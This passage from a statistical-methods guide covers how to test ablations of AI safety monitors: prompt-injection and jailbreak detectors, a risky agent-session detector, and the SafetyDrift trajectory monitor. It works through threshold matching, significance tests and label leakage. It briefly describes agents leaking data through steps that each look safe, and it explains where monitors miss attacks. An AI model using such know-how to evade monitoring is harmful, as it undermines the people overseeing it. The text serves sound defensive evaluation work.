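Accuracy has the opposite bias when attacks are rare, as in the 200-session example. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) compares two sets of inputs for detecting malicious software packages, using real data with 354 malicious packages and 122,042 benign ones. With the older inputs, the detector caught 156 malicious packages and raised 1,218 false alarms. With the newer inputs, it caught 242 and raised 1,210 false alarms. Recall rose from 44% to 68%, but accuracy rose only from 98.84% to 98.92%. A detector that never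 raised an alarm would have been 99.71% accurate.

### Comparing versions at an equal false-alarm rate

The package comparison is easy to interpret because the two versions raised almost the same number of false alarms, about 1% of the benign packages. An evaluator can arrange this by setting a separate threshold for each version using benign validation sessions. With 2,000 of these sessions and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The evaluator then compares how many attacked test sessions each version catches.

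Suppose that removing the argument hash from the monitor makes its scores run slightly lower on the 200 test sessions.

| Version | Threshold | Attacked sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hash | 0.50 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 180 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Without hash, old threshold | 0.50 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 180 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Without hash, matched threshold | 0.42 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 180 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

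At the old threshold, removing the inputs seems to raise accuracy by one point and lower F1 by one point. When the thresholds are set so that both versions produce the same number of false alarms, they catch the same number of attacks, so both changes came from the threshold.

Matching false-alarm rates can reverse a ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), against 48.5% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2. But the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, and Prompt Guard 2 only 0.4%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match that 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks.

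Two versions of a classifier can stay under the same false-alarm limit and still have different false-alarm rates. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use held-out data to choose the threshold with the best F1 among those that keep false alarms at or below 1%, then apply it to all 16 benchmarks. This rule is sensible for deployment, but it could leave one version at 0.3% and another at 1%. When they compare their detector with a competitor, they reset their detector's threshold to match the competitor's published false-alarm rate.

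The evaluator must also choose a threshold and decide what to count. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors and set each 1% threshold on the same benign cases used for the evaluation. Liu notes that this favours the detectors, since a deployed system needs its threshold in advance. In an ablation, both versions of the classifier get the same advantage, so it probably distorts the difference between their scores less than the scores themselves.

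If an alarm ends the whole session, the versions being compared should interrupt the same share of benign sessions. In Liu's study, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign tool outputs at its default threshold but would have stopped 59.8% of benign tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

Some gains remain after matching. Liu also tested Sheltron, a detector that can take the user's goal as an extra input. The table gives the share of attacks it caught on three benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

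| Benchmark | With the user's goal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| τ-bench (customer-service agents) | 65.4% | 95.2% |
| BIPIA (e-mail, tables and code) | 8.0% | 57.2% |

A shifted threshold can't explain these gains. However, Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe using the goal this way, so its training may not have prepared it to handle a goal, and Liu did not retrain it. The result is a good reason to leave the goal out of this model, but it isn't evidence about a detector trained with the goal from the start.

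The right false-alarm rate depends on how bad misses are compared with false alarms. It usually has to be low because benign prompts often dominate real traffic, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues. At a million benign sessions a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. A sensible default is to choose one false-alarm rate before the experiment, use the detection rate at that false-alarm rate as the main score, and report AUC beside it.

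### An ablation of a 42-input detector

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, built a detector of risky agent sessions that is small enough for a full set of group removals. It uses gradient boosting, a way of building boosted trees that fits each tree to the errors left by the trees before it. The detector has 180 trees and 42 inputs in five groups:

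- Prompt (11 inputs): the length and wording of the current text.
- Session (8): running summaries of the agent's behaviour, such as retries, refused actions and the variety of tools used.
- Tool (6): the tool that the agent proposes to use now, and whether it suits the user's request.
- Context (6): whether outside or sensitive material is present.
- Trajectory (11): how risk builds up from turn to turn. The paper calls these inputs "fraud-inspired".

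Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 synthetic sessions from templates and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The test set has 1,200 benign and 1,200 attacked sessions. The detector scores a session at every turn, which gives about 6,000 test cases. Every turn of a session that ends in an unsafe action counts as attacked, including early turns that look harmless.

In this study, AUC and F1 are calculated over turns, but the share of attacks blocked over sessions. One timely alarm can stop a session, so the detector can miss many attacked turns and still block most attacks. In the paper's main results, it flags 66% of attacked turns and blocks 92% of attacks.

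The scores also diverge widely in those main results. A classifier that uses the text of the current turn has a much better AUC than a keyword filter (0.85 versus 0.63), but it has a lower F1 (0.26 versus 0.40) and blocks fewer attacks (15% versus 68%). Both have a precision of 1.00 and raise almost no false alarms, so the text classifier's threshold is probably too strict to make use of its better ranking.

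For the ablation, Yu and colleagues trained the detector on each group alone, on all the groups except one, and on all five.

| Groups used | Inputs | AUC | F1 | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 11 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Session only | 8 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Tool only | 6 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Context only | 6 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Trajectory only | 11 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
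| All but prompt | 31 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| All but session | 34 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| All but tool | 36 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| All but context | 36 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| All but trajectory | 31 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| All five | 42 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Parts of the design are sound. Yu and colleagues split the data by session, so turns from one session stay together. Some trajectory inputs record whether a recipient or file is new, judged against lists drawn only from benign training sessions. However, the same templates produced the training and test sessions, which makes the test easier than one with new scenarios. Yu and colleagues don't mention retuning the smaller versions, and their ablation table has no false-alarm rates or margins of error.

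The tool-only row shows how much the missing false-alarm rates matter. Its F1 of 0.00 means this version flagged almost no attacked turns, although its AUC of 0.65 is better than chance. Every attack in the study lasts at least two turns, so at least 2,400 of the roughly 6,000 test cases are attacked turns, and flagging everything would have given an F1 of at least 0.57. The zero therefore comes from the threshold and doesn't show that the tool inputs are uninformative.

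Removing the context group raises F1 from 0.81 to 0.82 and the share of attacks blocked from 0.94 to 0.97, which is about 36 more of the 1,200 attacked sessions. AUC stays at 0.96. The context inputs therefore seem to add little or nothing to the other four groups on these data. The context-only version has an AUC of 0.67, so these inputs do carry some information, but the other groups presumably supply most of that information too.

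The table doesn't establish that context makes the detector worse, because the version without it may simply raise more alarms, which would block more attacks and could also raise F1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the rule above implies that an F1 of 0.81 rises with each extra alarm on a turn with more than about a 41% chance of being attacked. Comparing the two versions at the same false-alarm rate would show whether the 36 sessions were a real improvement.

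Removing the tool group lowers F1 by 0.04 but raises the share of blocked attacks by 0.01, so whether a developer would keep these inputs depends on which score they use.

Removing the session group leaves AUC at 0.96 but cuts F1 from 0.81 to 0.65 and the share of attacks blocked from 0.94 to 0.86. The ranking may be as good as before and the new threshold too strict, in which case resetting it would recover most of the loss. Or the ranking may have worsened only among the highest-scoring turns, which would barely change AUC. For example, a 20-point fall in detection that occurs only at false-alarm rates below 5% lowers AUC by at most 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. These results show that this version performed worse at the threshold used, but not that the session inputs carry information that the other groups lack.

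Yu and colleagues write that removing the trajectory group causes the largest degradation, and that removing any other group has a neutral or marginal effect. The first claim holds for blocked attacks, which fall to 0.76 without the trajectory group, but not for F1, which falls by 0.16 without the session group and by 0.13 without the trajectory group. Removing either the trajectory or the prompt group lowers AUC to 0.92. Removing the prompt group also lowers F1 by 0.06 and blocked attacks by 0.07, which does not seem marginal. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the trajectory group contributes most to blocking attacks in these synthetic sessions.

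The results for the detector with all 42 inputs also differ between the paper's two tables. In the main results, it has an AUC of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.76, and it blocks 92% of attacks. In the ablation, those figures are 0.96, 0.81 and 94%. The paper does not explain the difference. F1 is higher in the ablation although AUC is slightly lower, which suggests a different threshold, but a different training run or set of test cases could also be responsible.

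The difference of 0.05 in F1 between the two tables is five times the apparent gain from removing context. A reader can still compare rows within the ablation table, assuming that they share one setup, but should not compare them with the main results. Comparing the 0.82 without context with the main table's 0.76 would make the gain look like 0.06 instead of 0.01. Fomin's paper has a similar mismatch, with an AUC of 0.838 in the main table and 0.867 at the start of an ablation, but a footnote gives the reasons. The ablation averages AUC over datasets instead of pooling all the cases, and it uses a different regularisation strength.

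## Checking whether the gain is larger than chance

Even a fair comparison can show a gain by chance. Suppose a company retrains its monitor without one input and tests both versions on the same 600 tool calls. Accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, which is 24 more correct answers. On a different 600 calls, the retrained version might have got 40 more right than the original, or 5 fewer.

### Where luck comes in

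The choice of test cases is only one source of luck. Training on different sessions would have changed the weights of both versions, as would a different seed if training involves randomness. And if the company tried removing each of ten inputs separately and is reporting the best result, it probably picked the luckiest one.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of random variation in comparisons between classifiers: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learner, and wrong labels. If 5% of test cases have randomly wrong labels, no classifier can be expected to get its measured error below 5%.

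| Source of luck | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Test cases that are unrelated to each other | McNemar's test or paired bootstrap |
| Test cases that come in groups, such as sessions | Cluster bootstrap |
| Training data | 5×2 cross-validation test or corrected resampled t-test |
| Random seeds | Several paired training runs |
| Picking the best of several removals | Correction for multiple tests, then new test data |

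The checks an evaluator needs depend on the decision. Dietterich separates choosing between two trained classifiers from choosing between two ways of training one. A company about to deploy one of two finished monitors can treat their weights as fixed and account only for chance variation in the test cases. If it retrains every month and wants to know whether to leave the input out from now on, it also has to account for variation from the training data and random seeds.

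### Counting the disagreements

The two versions agree on most of the 600 calls.

| | Right without the input | Wrong without the input |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the input | 408 | 36 |
| Wrong with the input | 60 | 96 |

The 504 calls that both versions get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the two versions were equally accurate in general, each of the other 96 calls would be as likely to favour one as the other, and we would expect a split near 48 to 48. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

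χ² = (60 − 36)² / (60 + 36) = 6.0

Two equally accurate versions would produce a value at least this large about 1.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.014. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) uses this formula. Because counts are whole numbers, Dietterich subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a value of 5.5 and a p-value of about 0.02.

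A common mistake is to compare 74% with 78% as if they came from two separate sets of 600 calls. This unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.10 because it ignores that both versions classified the same calls. Dietterich found that the test too often detected differences that didn't exist in some simulations and often missed real differences on realistic data, and recommends never using it.

McNemar's test only works for right and wrong answers, so for F1, AUC or the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws 600 calls at random from the original 600, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the versions on that sample. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the range of the middle 95% of the differences as a 95% confidence interval. In this example, the interval for accuracy would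 run from about 0.8 to 7.2 points.

Thresholds set on validation data also depend partly on chance. A 1% threshold set on 2,000 benign sessions depends on the 20 highest scores, and its false-alarm rate on new sessions could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. To include this uncertainty, the evaluator should resample the validation sessions too, and reset both thresholds in each draw.

When attacks are rare, a test may be unable to distinguish even a large gain in recall from chance. Suppose that, out of 20 attacked sessions, the smaller version catches three attacks that the full version misses, and misses none that the full version catches. Recall rises by 15 points, but if the two versions were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same version 25% of the time. Even with no losses, the smaller version would need to catch at least six attacks that the full version misses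 to get a p-value below 0.05.

### Cases from the same session

The p-value of 0.014 is valid only if the 600 calls are independent. Suppose they come from 60 sessions of ten calls each. If removing the input fixes one call in a session, it will probably fix others in that session, since they involve the same task and often the same attack. Splitting the data by session doesn't make the calls within a test session independent.

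Score each call +1 if only the smaller version is right, −1 if only the full version is right, and 0 otherwise. If these scores have a correlation of 0.2 within a session, the variance of the average gain grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

McNemar's statistic falls from 6.0 to 6.0/2.8 = 2.1, and the p-value rises to about 0.14. The confidence interval widens to about −1.3 to 9.3 points. The 600 calls provide only as much information about the gain as 214 unrelated calls.

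The relevant correlation is between the gains. Two calls in a session can both be easy for both versions, which makes their accuracies correlated but adds nothing to the gain.

The evaluator can skip the formula and use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole sessions instead of single calls. Each resample takes 60 sessions at random, with repeats allowed, and includes all ten calls from each session. The bootstrap's confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a dozen or so sessions.

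The groups may also be larger than sessions. Leong's data contain 22 combinations of input values, and a classifier gives the same answer to every session with the same combination. A change to the classifier that flips its answer for one session therefore flips it for every session with that combination. A test that treats the 2,520 sessions as independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

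### Another training set, another seed

Many evaluators try to account for chance variation in the training data by splitting the data at random many times, retraining both versions of the classifier on each split, and running a t-test on the gains. Dietterich found that this method produces false positives far too often, and calls it unsafe. The t-test assumes that the gains are independent, but they aren't, because the splits reuse the same cases.

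Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, correct for the overlap. The ordinary t-test divides the variance of the gains by the number of splits J, which is the same as multiplying it by 1/J. Their corrected resampled t-test multiplies it by

1/J + (test cases / training cases).

Suppose the company has only 600 labelled cases. It randomly splits them 25 times into 540 for training and 60 for testing, and the gains average 4 points with a standard deviation of 6. The ordinary standard error is 6 × √(1/25) = 1.2 points, which gives t = 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.003. The corrected standard error is 6 × √(1/25 + 60/540) = 2.3 points, which gives t = 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.10. Extra splits barely help, because they don't change the 60/540 term.

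The correction is an approximation. Burk and colleagues offer it for refit removal in their software, but they note that nobody has specifically studied how well it works with this method.

Dietterich proposes the 5×2 cross-validation test. The evaluator divides the data in half five times, and each time trains both versions on one half, tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. This produces ten gains. The test divides the first gain by a standard error estimated from how much the two gains in each pair differ. Dietterich recommends it for learners that are fast enough to train ten times, and McNemar's test for those that can be trained only once. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which of the ten gains comes first. Alpaydin's version combines all ten, and in simulations it gave fewer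 false alarms and found more real differences. Both tests train each version on only half of the data, which is a drawback in an ablation because the value of an input can depend on how much training data there is.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of random seeds and data sampling on five deep-learning tasks. They reran the training 200 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally caused less than half as much variance. Retuning the settings caused about as much as changing the initial weights.

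So an evaluator who repeats an ablation with many seeds on one fixed split is averaging away one of the smaller sources of luck. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights gave an average no more precise than two fully independent runs would. The reason is the same as for calls in a session, and so is the formula. If k runs have a correlation of ρ because they share data or settings, the variance of their average is

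(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of one run. With ρ = 0.2, fifty runs are as good as 4.6 independent ones. Varying the data split along with the seeds lowers ρ. For small classifiers the case for doing this is even stronger, since a standard logistic regression reaches practically the same weights from any starting point.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different rules lead to the wrong conclusion. Under one rule, a method wins if it beats the other in a single run of each by about as much as a typical published improvement. This rule produced a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of the differences worth finding. They prefer to run both methods on many paired splits and calculate the share of splits on which one beats the other. Under their rule, that method wins if the confidence interval for this share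 lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. This rule produced false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the real differences. The simulations used 50 splits, which takes a lot of computing for a large network but little time for a four-input monitor.

### The best of ten removals

Suppose the company removed each of ten inputs in turn and the 4-point gain was the largest. Even if no removal has a real effect, some will show gains by luck. With 600 unrelated calls and 96 disagreements, the standard error of each gain is 1.6 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so luck alone would produce a largest gain of about 2.5 points on average.

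If the calls come from the 60 sessions, the standard error is 2.7 points. Even if none of the ten removals truly helped, the largest gain would be about 4.2 points by chance, slightly more than the company found. The true figures would be somewhat lower because all ten gains are measured against the same full version, so they tend to rise and fall together.

The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of inputs tested. With ten inputs, the McNemar p-value of 0.014 becomes 0.14, even before allowing for sessions. Holm's method starts the same way, then multiplies the next smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. Holm's method limits the chance of making any false discoveries, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the inputs it selects. Burk and colleagues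 suggest methods like Holm's for confirming a claim and methods like Benjamini-Hochberg for exploring. An evaluator can reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg to find inputs to investigate, but should use Holm's method before removing an input from a deployed monitor.

These corrections help decide whether a gain exists, but they don't make the estimate of its size more accurate. Suppose each of the ten removals really raises accuracy by 1 point. The best-scoring one will show a gain of about 3.5 points on the test set, so a company that reports that figure will overstate the gain by about 2.5 points. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot described this selection bias in 2010 and showed that overfitting in the choice of a model can affect performance as much as the choice of learning algorithm does.

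If the company instead used validation data to choose which input to drop, and used the test set only once, the winner's gain on the test set would average 1 point, as it should. If there are too few cases to set some aside, the evaluator can use nested cross-validation, which holds out one part of the data, runs the whole search on the rest, tests the winner on the held-out part, and repeats this for every part. Different rounds may drop different inputs, so the result estimates the benefit of the whole search, not the benefit of dropping any one input.

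The test set also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the evaluator needs about

7.85 × (share of cases where the versions disagree) / (gain)²

cases. At the 16% disagreement in the example, this is about 800 unrelated calls for a true gain of 4 points, and about 12,500 for a true gain of 1 point. If the calls come in sessions like those above, both numbers grow by the same factor of 2.8.

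### Confidence intervals when an input is worthless

The gain so far compares two trained versions of the classifier. Researchers often want an interval for a more general quantity, which is how much accuracy the best possible classifier would lose without the input. This true importance is exactly zero when the input adds nothing to the others, and the usual interval fails in that case.

Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, give the standard result for refit removal with squared error. In large samples, the estimated importance follows a normal distribution around the true value, with variance

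Var(ε² − ε₋ⱼ²) / n,

where ε is the error of the best possible prediction using all the inputs, ε₋ⱼ is the error of the best one without input j, and n is the number of cases. If the input adds nothing, the two best predictions are identical. Every difference is then zero, and so is the variance.

Real estimates still vary, because the trained versions are not the best possible ones. For example, a linear model might have noise with a variance of 1 and an input with a true weight of 0.01. If the part of that input that the others can't predict is normal with a variance of 1, the input's true importance is 0.0001, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.0008 for 600 cases. But the formula leaves out the error from estimating the weights. Estimating one unnecessary weight from 600 training cases adds about 1/600 = 0.0017 to the expected squared error, which is twice that standard error.

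Removing a group of inputs makes the problem worse. If a linear regression has 100 inputs of pure noise, with 600 cases for training and 600 for testing, removing those inputs typically produces a gain about five standard errors above zero. Of the two trained models, the smaller one does predict better, and a company would be right to deploy it. But the true importance of the noise inputs is zero, and a confidence interval calculated from the same results would almost never include zero.

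Brian Williamson and colleagues proposed sample splitting to deal with the vanishing variance. The evaluator scores the full version on one half of the test cases and the smaller version on the other half. The two scores then vary independently, so the variance of their difference stays above zero even if the versions are identical. However, the evaluator can no longer compare the versions on the same cases. In the 600-case example, each version is scored on 300 cases, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.5 points and the p-value from 0.014 to about 0.25. Sample splitting also assumes that both versions are close to the best possible, so it doesn't remove the error from estimating 100 useless weights.

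To test whether an input adds any information, Zheng and Raskutti favour another method, the generalized covariance measure. It predicts both the label and input j from the other inputs, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and averages the products. If the input adds nothing, the average should be near zero, and its variance doesn't vanish. In their linear model with a weak input, refit removal needs about four times as many cases to be equally precise. But the generalized covariance measure can miss an input completely. For example, if the label is the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, the products average to zero even though the input determines the label.

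A developer choosing between two trained monitors needs only the paired tests, because they compare those monitors directly. Sample splitting and the covariance measure are for testing claims about the input itself, such as the claim that response length adds no information about attacks beyond what the other inputs provide.

### How recent safety papers test their ablations

Practice varies a lot. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* uses 10 paired runs, while Yu and colleagues present a table without margins of error.

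Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, do more than many researchers to check whether differences are larger than chance. Their detector tracks how closely a language model's activations align with a "harm direction" across layers, summarises the pattern in seven numbers, and feeds these to a small neural network. They average F1 over three seeds and conclude from a paired bootstrap over the test prompts that differences of at least 0.5 points (on a 0–100 scale) are statistically significant.

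They then remove three of the seven inputs one at a time, using three different language models.

| Input removed | Fall in average F1 on the three models |
|---|---|
| Layer where the harm signal first appears | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average alignment over all layers | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Curvature of the pattern | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that removing any feature lowers performance, which they say confirms that the features contribute independently. By their own 0.5-point standard, only the first removal lowers it reliably. Variation between seeds could explain much of the drop from the other two. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 0.3 or less, and at 0.3 the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 0.24. Performance did fall in all three models for both of these removals, which is some evidence of a real effect. But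 the models share the same test prompts, so these six falls are weaker evidence than six separate results would be.

A reader can sometimes test an ablation even when the paper reports no test. For example, removing the context group from Yu and colleagues' detector cut its missed attacks from about 72 to about 36 out of 1,200. The paper doesn't give the number of attacks that one version caught and the other missed, but it can't exceed 72 + 36 = 108. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 36²/108 = 12, and the p-value is at most about 0.0005. Because the reported figures are rounded, the true gain could be as small as 24 sessions, which would lower the minimum statistic to 5.3 and raise the maximum p-value to about 0.02.

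If the sessions were independent, luck in the test set probably wouldn't explain the extra blocked attacks. But the sessions came from templates. If each template had produced 100 of the attacked test sessions, a correlation of 0.05 between the gains on sessions from the same template would increase the variance about sixfold. A test statistic of 12 would then fall to 2, with a p-value of about 0.16.

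## Checking that both versions were asked the same question

A gain in accuracy that is too large to be due to chance can still be an artefact if removing the input also changed the correct answers. This can happen when the input helps determine the label.

### When an input is part of the label

Doctors in intensive care grade liver failure from 0 to 4 by comparing the bilirubin in a patient's blood with fixed thresholds. The grade is 0 up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre and 4 above 11.9. In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) trained a neural network to predict this grade from 43 measurements, including bilirubin. It was right on 97% of the test data. A network trained without bilirubin was right on 76%, about the share of cases with grade 0, so always answering 0 would have worked as well.

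*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) calls this fault feature-to-target leakage. The first network had mostly learned the definition of the grade, which the doctors already knew.

The labels stayed the same in that comparison. If a hospital also removed bilirubin from the grading rule, by entering a normal value of 1.0 for everyone, every patient would get a grade of 0, and a model that always answered 0 would be 100% accurate. Removing bilirubin would then raise accuracy by 3 points instead of lowering it by 21, but the model would be useless for finding liver failure.

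### How SafetyDrift labels an agent's steps

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict when an AI agent will cause harm, such as a data leak, through a series of steps that each look safe. They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment and collected 357 traces, or records of individual runs, containing 2,947 steps in total. The agent's 40 tasks covered data handling, research and communication, system administration, and code debugging.

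They describe the agent's state after each step along three dimensions:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials).
- Tool escalation is the most powerful ability it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network).
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone (fully, partially or not at all).

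These make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, tried in order, map each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, accessing credentials is enough for "elevated", while sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action together count as "violated". The twelfth rule labels everything else safe. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity set the values of the dimensions for 85% of the steps, and another language model, Claude Haiku, set them for the rest.

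A Markov model then predicts the next level from the current one. Training it only requires counting how often each level led to each next level, here across 2,375 transitions in 285 training traces. An agent at "mild", for instance, stayed there 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time, and moved to "violated" 13% of the time.

For the ablation, Dhodapkar and Pishori removed one dimension at a time and measured how often the model predicted the next state correctly in the other 72 traces.

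| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three dimensions | 74.0% |
| Without tool escalation | 72.4% |
| Without data exposure | 80.9% |

The paper attributes the gain of about 7 points to redundancy. Agents that access sensitive data nearly always move to more powerful tools in the same step or the next, so data exposure adds no information beyond what tool escalation already provides.

### Why redundancy does not explain the gain

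If an input is merely redundant, removing it should not change accuracy. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, refitting without one of them left accuracy at 100%. For accuracy to rise, the redundant input must also have done some harm. The usual explanation is that the model made errors because it had too little data for the number of quantities it had to learn.

The learning curve suggests that little accuracy is lost to limited data. Accuracy was 65.6% with 35 traces, 72.3% with 178, and about 74% with all 357. As a rule of thumb, doubling the data halves the loss. The last doubling added about 1.7 points, so unlimited data would add roughly another 1.7, a quarter of the gain that needs explaining.

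The ablation probably used the five-level model, because the full version's 74.0% matches the end of the learning curve, which Dhodapkar and Pishori discuss in terms of that model. If the ablation instead used a model of all 60 combinations, estimation could matter more, since they say that model would benefit most from extra traces.

### How the removal may have changed the labels

Eleven of the twelve rules use data exposure. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't explain how they removed a dimension, but they write that removing one eliminates every rule that depends on it. Removing data exposure this way would leave only the twelfth rule, so every state would be safe and accuracy would be 100%. The 80.9% must therefore come from some other procedure.

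An invented trace shows how much the procedure matters. Its last three columns give the results of the published rules with data exposure at its actual value, fixed at "credentials", and fixed at "none".

| Step | Actual level | Fixed at "credentials" | Fixed at "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists public files | Safe | Elevated | Safe |
| Reads internal notes | Safe | Elevated | Safe |
| Reads customer records | Mild | Elevated | Safe |
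| Saves a summary | Mild | Elevated | Safe |
| Reads a password file | Elevated | Elevated | Safe |
| E-mails the summary outside | Violated | Violated | Safe |

The actual level stays the same in two of the five transitions. It stays the same in four when data exposure is fixed at "credentials", and in all five when it is fixed at "none". A model that always predicted "no change" would go from 40% accuracy to 80% (missing only the e-mail) or 100% without having learned anything.

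There are several ways to remove data exposure, and they have different consequences.

| What happens to data exposure | What the model has to predict | What a 7-point gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at "none" or "public" | One level, safe | Impossible, because accuracy would be 100% |
| Fixed at "internal" | Two levels, safe and mild | The labels changed |
| Fixed at "sensitive" | Four levels, from mild up | The labels changed |
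| Fixed at "credentials", or deleted from the conditions of each rule | Three levels, from elevated up | The labels changed |
| Dropped from the state, with no risk levels | 12 combinations of tool and reversibility | The labels changed |
| Hidden from the model, with the original labels kept | The original five levels | The model predicts better |

The last procedure would be a fair comparison, and it could produce a gain because the full model uses only the current level, which discards some of what the three dimensions record. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that a model that also used the previous level reached 81.6%, so the current level lacks some useful information. It would be surprising, though, if tool escalation and reversibility alone predicted the original levels so well when nearly every rule depends on data exposure.

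Their reason for keeping data exposure as an input also suggests that the labels changed. They say that without it, an agent running code with public data would get the same risk level as one running code with credentials, and that the monitor is meant to assess risk accurately, not just to predict the next state. This is a good reason to keep it, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that data exposure is redundant, because an input that separates these two cases provides information that tool escalation doesn't.

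They also use the ablation to check the twelve rules, arguing that a change of at most 7 points shows the analysis isn't brittle. Next-state accuracy can't show this, because rules that labelled everything safe would score 100%.

### Comparing each version with "no change"

For every level in the published transition table, the most likely next level is the current one. The probability of staying at the same level is 54% for "safe", 74% for "mild", 81% for "elevated", 93% for "critical" and 100% for "violated". A model that picks the most likely next level from this table therefore always predicts "no change". If the ablation worked this way, the full version's 74.0% is the share of test transitions in which the level stayed the same.

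The source of the gain can be tested by counting, for each version, how often the state stays the same under the labels used to score that version. If this share also rises from about 74% to 81%, the labels became steadier and the model learned nothing new. If the labels and the 74% baseline are unchanged, the smaller version beats the baseline by 7 points. Dhodapkar and Pishori promise to release the labelled traces, which would make the count easy.

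The no-change baseline, which repeats the previous label, is often hard to beat when labels come in long runs. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, examined a dataset that records whether the electricity price in New South Wales rises or falls in each half-hour. The baseline is right 85% of the time on this dataset, compared with 51% if successive labels were independent. Only two of the adaptive classifiers tested did better, and Žliobaitė recommends reporting the baseline next to any accuracy on such data.

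Preparing data differently can change the baseline too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives an example in which repeating the last label is right 43% of the time on the original version of a dataset and 75% on a normalised version. A classifier could gain 30 points between the two versions and owe all of it to the order of the labels. The same paper describes a corrected score, Kappa-Temporal, which is usually calculated as

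(accuracy − no-change accuracy) / (1 − no-change accuracy).

A model that always predicts "no change" scores zero, no matter how rarely the labels change. If both SafetyDrift versions do this, both score zero and the 7-point gain disappears.

### Is tool escalation the most informative dimension?

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude from the 1.6-point fall in accuracy that tool escalation is the most informative dimension. Subtracting the 2,375 training transitions from the 2,947 steps leaves about 572 for testing, so the fall amounts to about nine transitions.

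The paper doesn't say how often only one version was right. If that happened on 15% of transitions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points, assuming the transitions were independent. But the 72 test traces average about eight transitions each, and a correlation of 0.2 within traces would raise the standard error to 2.5 points. The fall could then easily be due to chance, while the 7-point gain would be nearly three standard errors from zero.

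Other figures in the paper suggest that 1.6 points is too small to interpret. The five-level model's accuracy is 75.3% in one table and 74.0% in the ablation, a difference of 1.3 points even though neither figure involves removing an input. At the end of the learning curve, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

Nine of the twelve rules use tool escalation, so the version without it may have had different labels from both of the others. If Dhodapkar and Pishori fixed tool escalation at "reading", for example, no state could be "critical" or "violated". Even a much larger test set wouldn't settle the matter.

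### The comparison with language-model judges

The paper also compares whole monitors, using the same labels throughout. Of the 72 test traces, 38 reach "violated" and 34 don't. One competing monitor, Claude Haiku, judges whether each step is a violation, either from that step alone or with the three most recent actions as context.

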